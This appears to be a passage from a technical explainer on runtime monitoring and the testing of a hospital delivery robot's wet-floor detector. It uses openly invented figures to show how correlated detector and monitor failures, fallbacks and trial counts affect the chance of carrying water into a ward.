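The figures in this example are invented. In the new building, the detector misses 40 per cent of wet floors, and the monitor catches 70 per cent of those misses. The probability of a silent miss at each wet crossing is

0.40 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.12

If one delivery in 20 crosses a spill, 6 deliveries in 1,000 bring water into the ward. That is 60 times the hospital's limit of one in 10,000. Over ten independent wet crossings, the probability of at least one silent miss is

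1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

A monitor that catches most errors therefore leaves a robot that will probably carry water into the ward within ten wet crossings.

The real crossings are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that on one day in five the light is so diffuse that half of all wet floors cause a silent miss, while on other days only 2.5 per cent do. The average is still 12 per cent, but the chance of at least one silent miss in a day's ten crossings is now 38 per cent. If the robot instead crosses the same puddle ten times and the outcome is always the same, the chance is 12 per cent.

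| Assumption | Silent misses per wet crossing | At least one in ten crossings | Average number in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent crossings | 12% | 72% | 1.2 |
| Good and bad days | 12% | 38% | 1.2 |
| Same puddle, same outcome | 12% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Independent, but monitor catches only 30% of misses | 28% | 96% | 2.8 |

In the first three rows, the ward gets wet equally often on average. Correlation between crossings makes clean days more likely but bad days much worse. With the single puddle, a bad day has ten wet entries. A short trial can therefore look reassuring even though the average has not improved.

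The last row shows the more harmful kind of correlation, between the detector's errors and the monitor's. The calculation depends on the share of *missed spills* that trigger an alarm. If the detector and the monitor tend to fail on the same images, that share could be 30 per cent even when the monitor raises an alarm on 70 per cent of all images from the new building. An engineer who used the 70 per cent figure would then overestimate how often the monitor catches a missed spill.

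Monitors that use different information can miss errors almost independently. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, each of the three monitors on its own reduced the share of ordinary images with an undetected error from 20.2 per cent to about 16 per cent. If their misses had been independent, all three together would have reduced it to 10.0 per cent, close to the actual 10.5 per cent. This encouraging result holds only for ordinary images.

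The figures above assume that the robot returns to normal after each alarm. If it instead takes the route over the mat for all later deliveries, the first alarm protects every crossing that follows. At each wet crossing, the probability of a miss with an alarm is 0.28 and that of a miss without one is 0.12, so an alarm usually comes before the first silent miss. The chance of at least one wet entry in ten independent crossings falls from 72 to 30 per cent. Keeping to the mat route after an alarm makes no difference for the puddle that never triggers one.

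The calculation also assumes that every alarm prevents harm. If one alarm in ten comes too late and the fallback fails after one timely alarm in 20, the probability of a wet entry per wet crossing rises to

0.40 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

### A test protocol

No published experiment seems to have tested a learned safety automaton, a learned labelling function, an OOD trigger and a fallback together. The closest experiments each leave out at least one part. The taxiing aircraft of Sinha and colleagues had a learned detector, a calibrated alarm and a fallback, but no safety automaton. Scarbro and Mangal's shields acted on learned labels but had no OOD trigger, and in their tests they stopped counting when the robot got stuck. Li and colleagues estimated an automaton's state from learned labels, but they supplied the automaton themselves and had no fallback. It is therefore unknown how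 the errors of the four parts combine, and a hospital would have to measure this on its own robot.

A useful test repeats the same deliveries with four versions of the robot: one with no monitor, one with the real monitor, one in which a person who knows the true labels triggers the fallback at the first dangerous error, and one that always uses the fallback. The version with the human trigger shows the most harm the fallback can prevent, which was less than half in the moving-box runs. The version that always uses the fallback shows whether the monitor is worth having. If sending the robot over the mat on every trip adds only slightly more delay than the monitor's alarms do, the hospital should do that and drop the monitor.

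Engineers must choose the test environments before they tune anything. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training images in the test set. Dario and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data by runway: 22 for training, 5 for validation and 79 others for testing. The hospital should likewise keep whole buildings out of the data used for the detector, the monitor's threshold and the automaton, and test on those buildings.

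The number of buildings limits what the test can establish. If the robot is tested in ten randomly chosen buildings and passes in all of them, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of buildings where it would fail is still 26 per cent. Taking more photographs in the same ten buildings doesn't lower that limit.

The test should also include shifts that nobody used for tuning. If engineers chose the threshold with darkened and noisy images, they should test it with a scratched lens, new floor polish and a mat that has stopped working. The warehouse study had an easier test, because it used 2,000 images of the unfamiliar environment for validation during training. Once engineers adjust the monitor after a failed test, that test becomes part of the tuning data, and they need a new one.

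Random trials rarely find the worst combinations, so engineers should also search for them. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2021) uses a program that varies a simulated scene and concentrates on variations that bring the vehicle closer to breaking its safety rule. In a lane-keeping task, the program found failures that did not occur in uniformly random tests. In another task, a car had to brake for traffic cones around a broken-down vehicle without being hit from behind. The program found that when the broken-down vehicle was nearly the same colour as the cones, the perception network misjudged the distance, so the car braked too early and the one behind ran into it.

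Ghosh and colleagues used the failures to estimate where perception was unreliable, then redesigned the controller to account for it. The final braking rule trusted the network's distance estimate only below 16.5 metres, instead of 25, and the search found no more failures. They point out that this does not guarantee there are none. For the hospital, the search could vary the floor, the lighting and the place of the spill, and look for cases where the detector reports "not wet", the monitor raises no alarm and the robot reaches the airlock. The failures it finds are useful for redesigning the system, but how often they appear in the search is not an estimate of how often they would occur in operation.

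To estimate that frequency, the hospital needs random trials, and it should fix their number in advance. The earlier rule of 3/n for test images applies to whole trials too. More exactly, to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the hospital needs n independent trials without a failure, where

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Claim | Trials needed without a failure |
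|---|---|
| Fewer than 12% of wet crossings end in a wet entry | 24 |
| Fewer than 1% | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Fewer than one wet entry in 10,000 ordinary deliveries | about 30,000 |

At six deliveries an hour, 30,000 deliveries would take one robot about seven months, working day and night. Staging spills would shorten the test. The hospital's limit amounts to 0.2 per cent of wet crossings, so 1,500 staged crossings without a wet entry support the same claim. If one crossing fails, the required total rises to about 2,400. Staged trials don't cover water that reaches the ward in other ways, and they assume that one delivery in 20 still involves a wet crossing in the new building.

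The trials also have to be independent. If the staff pour 100 puddles and the robot crosses each one 15 times with the same result every time, the 1,500 crossings count as only 100 independent trials. A perfect record then supports a limit of about 3 per cent, which is 15 times too high.
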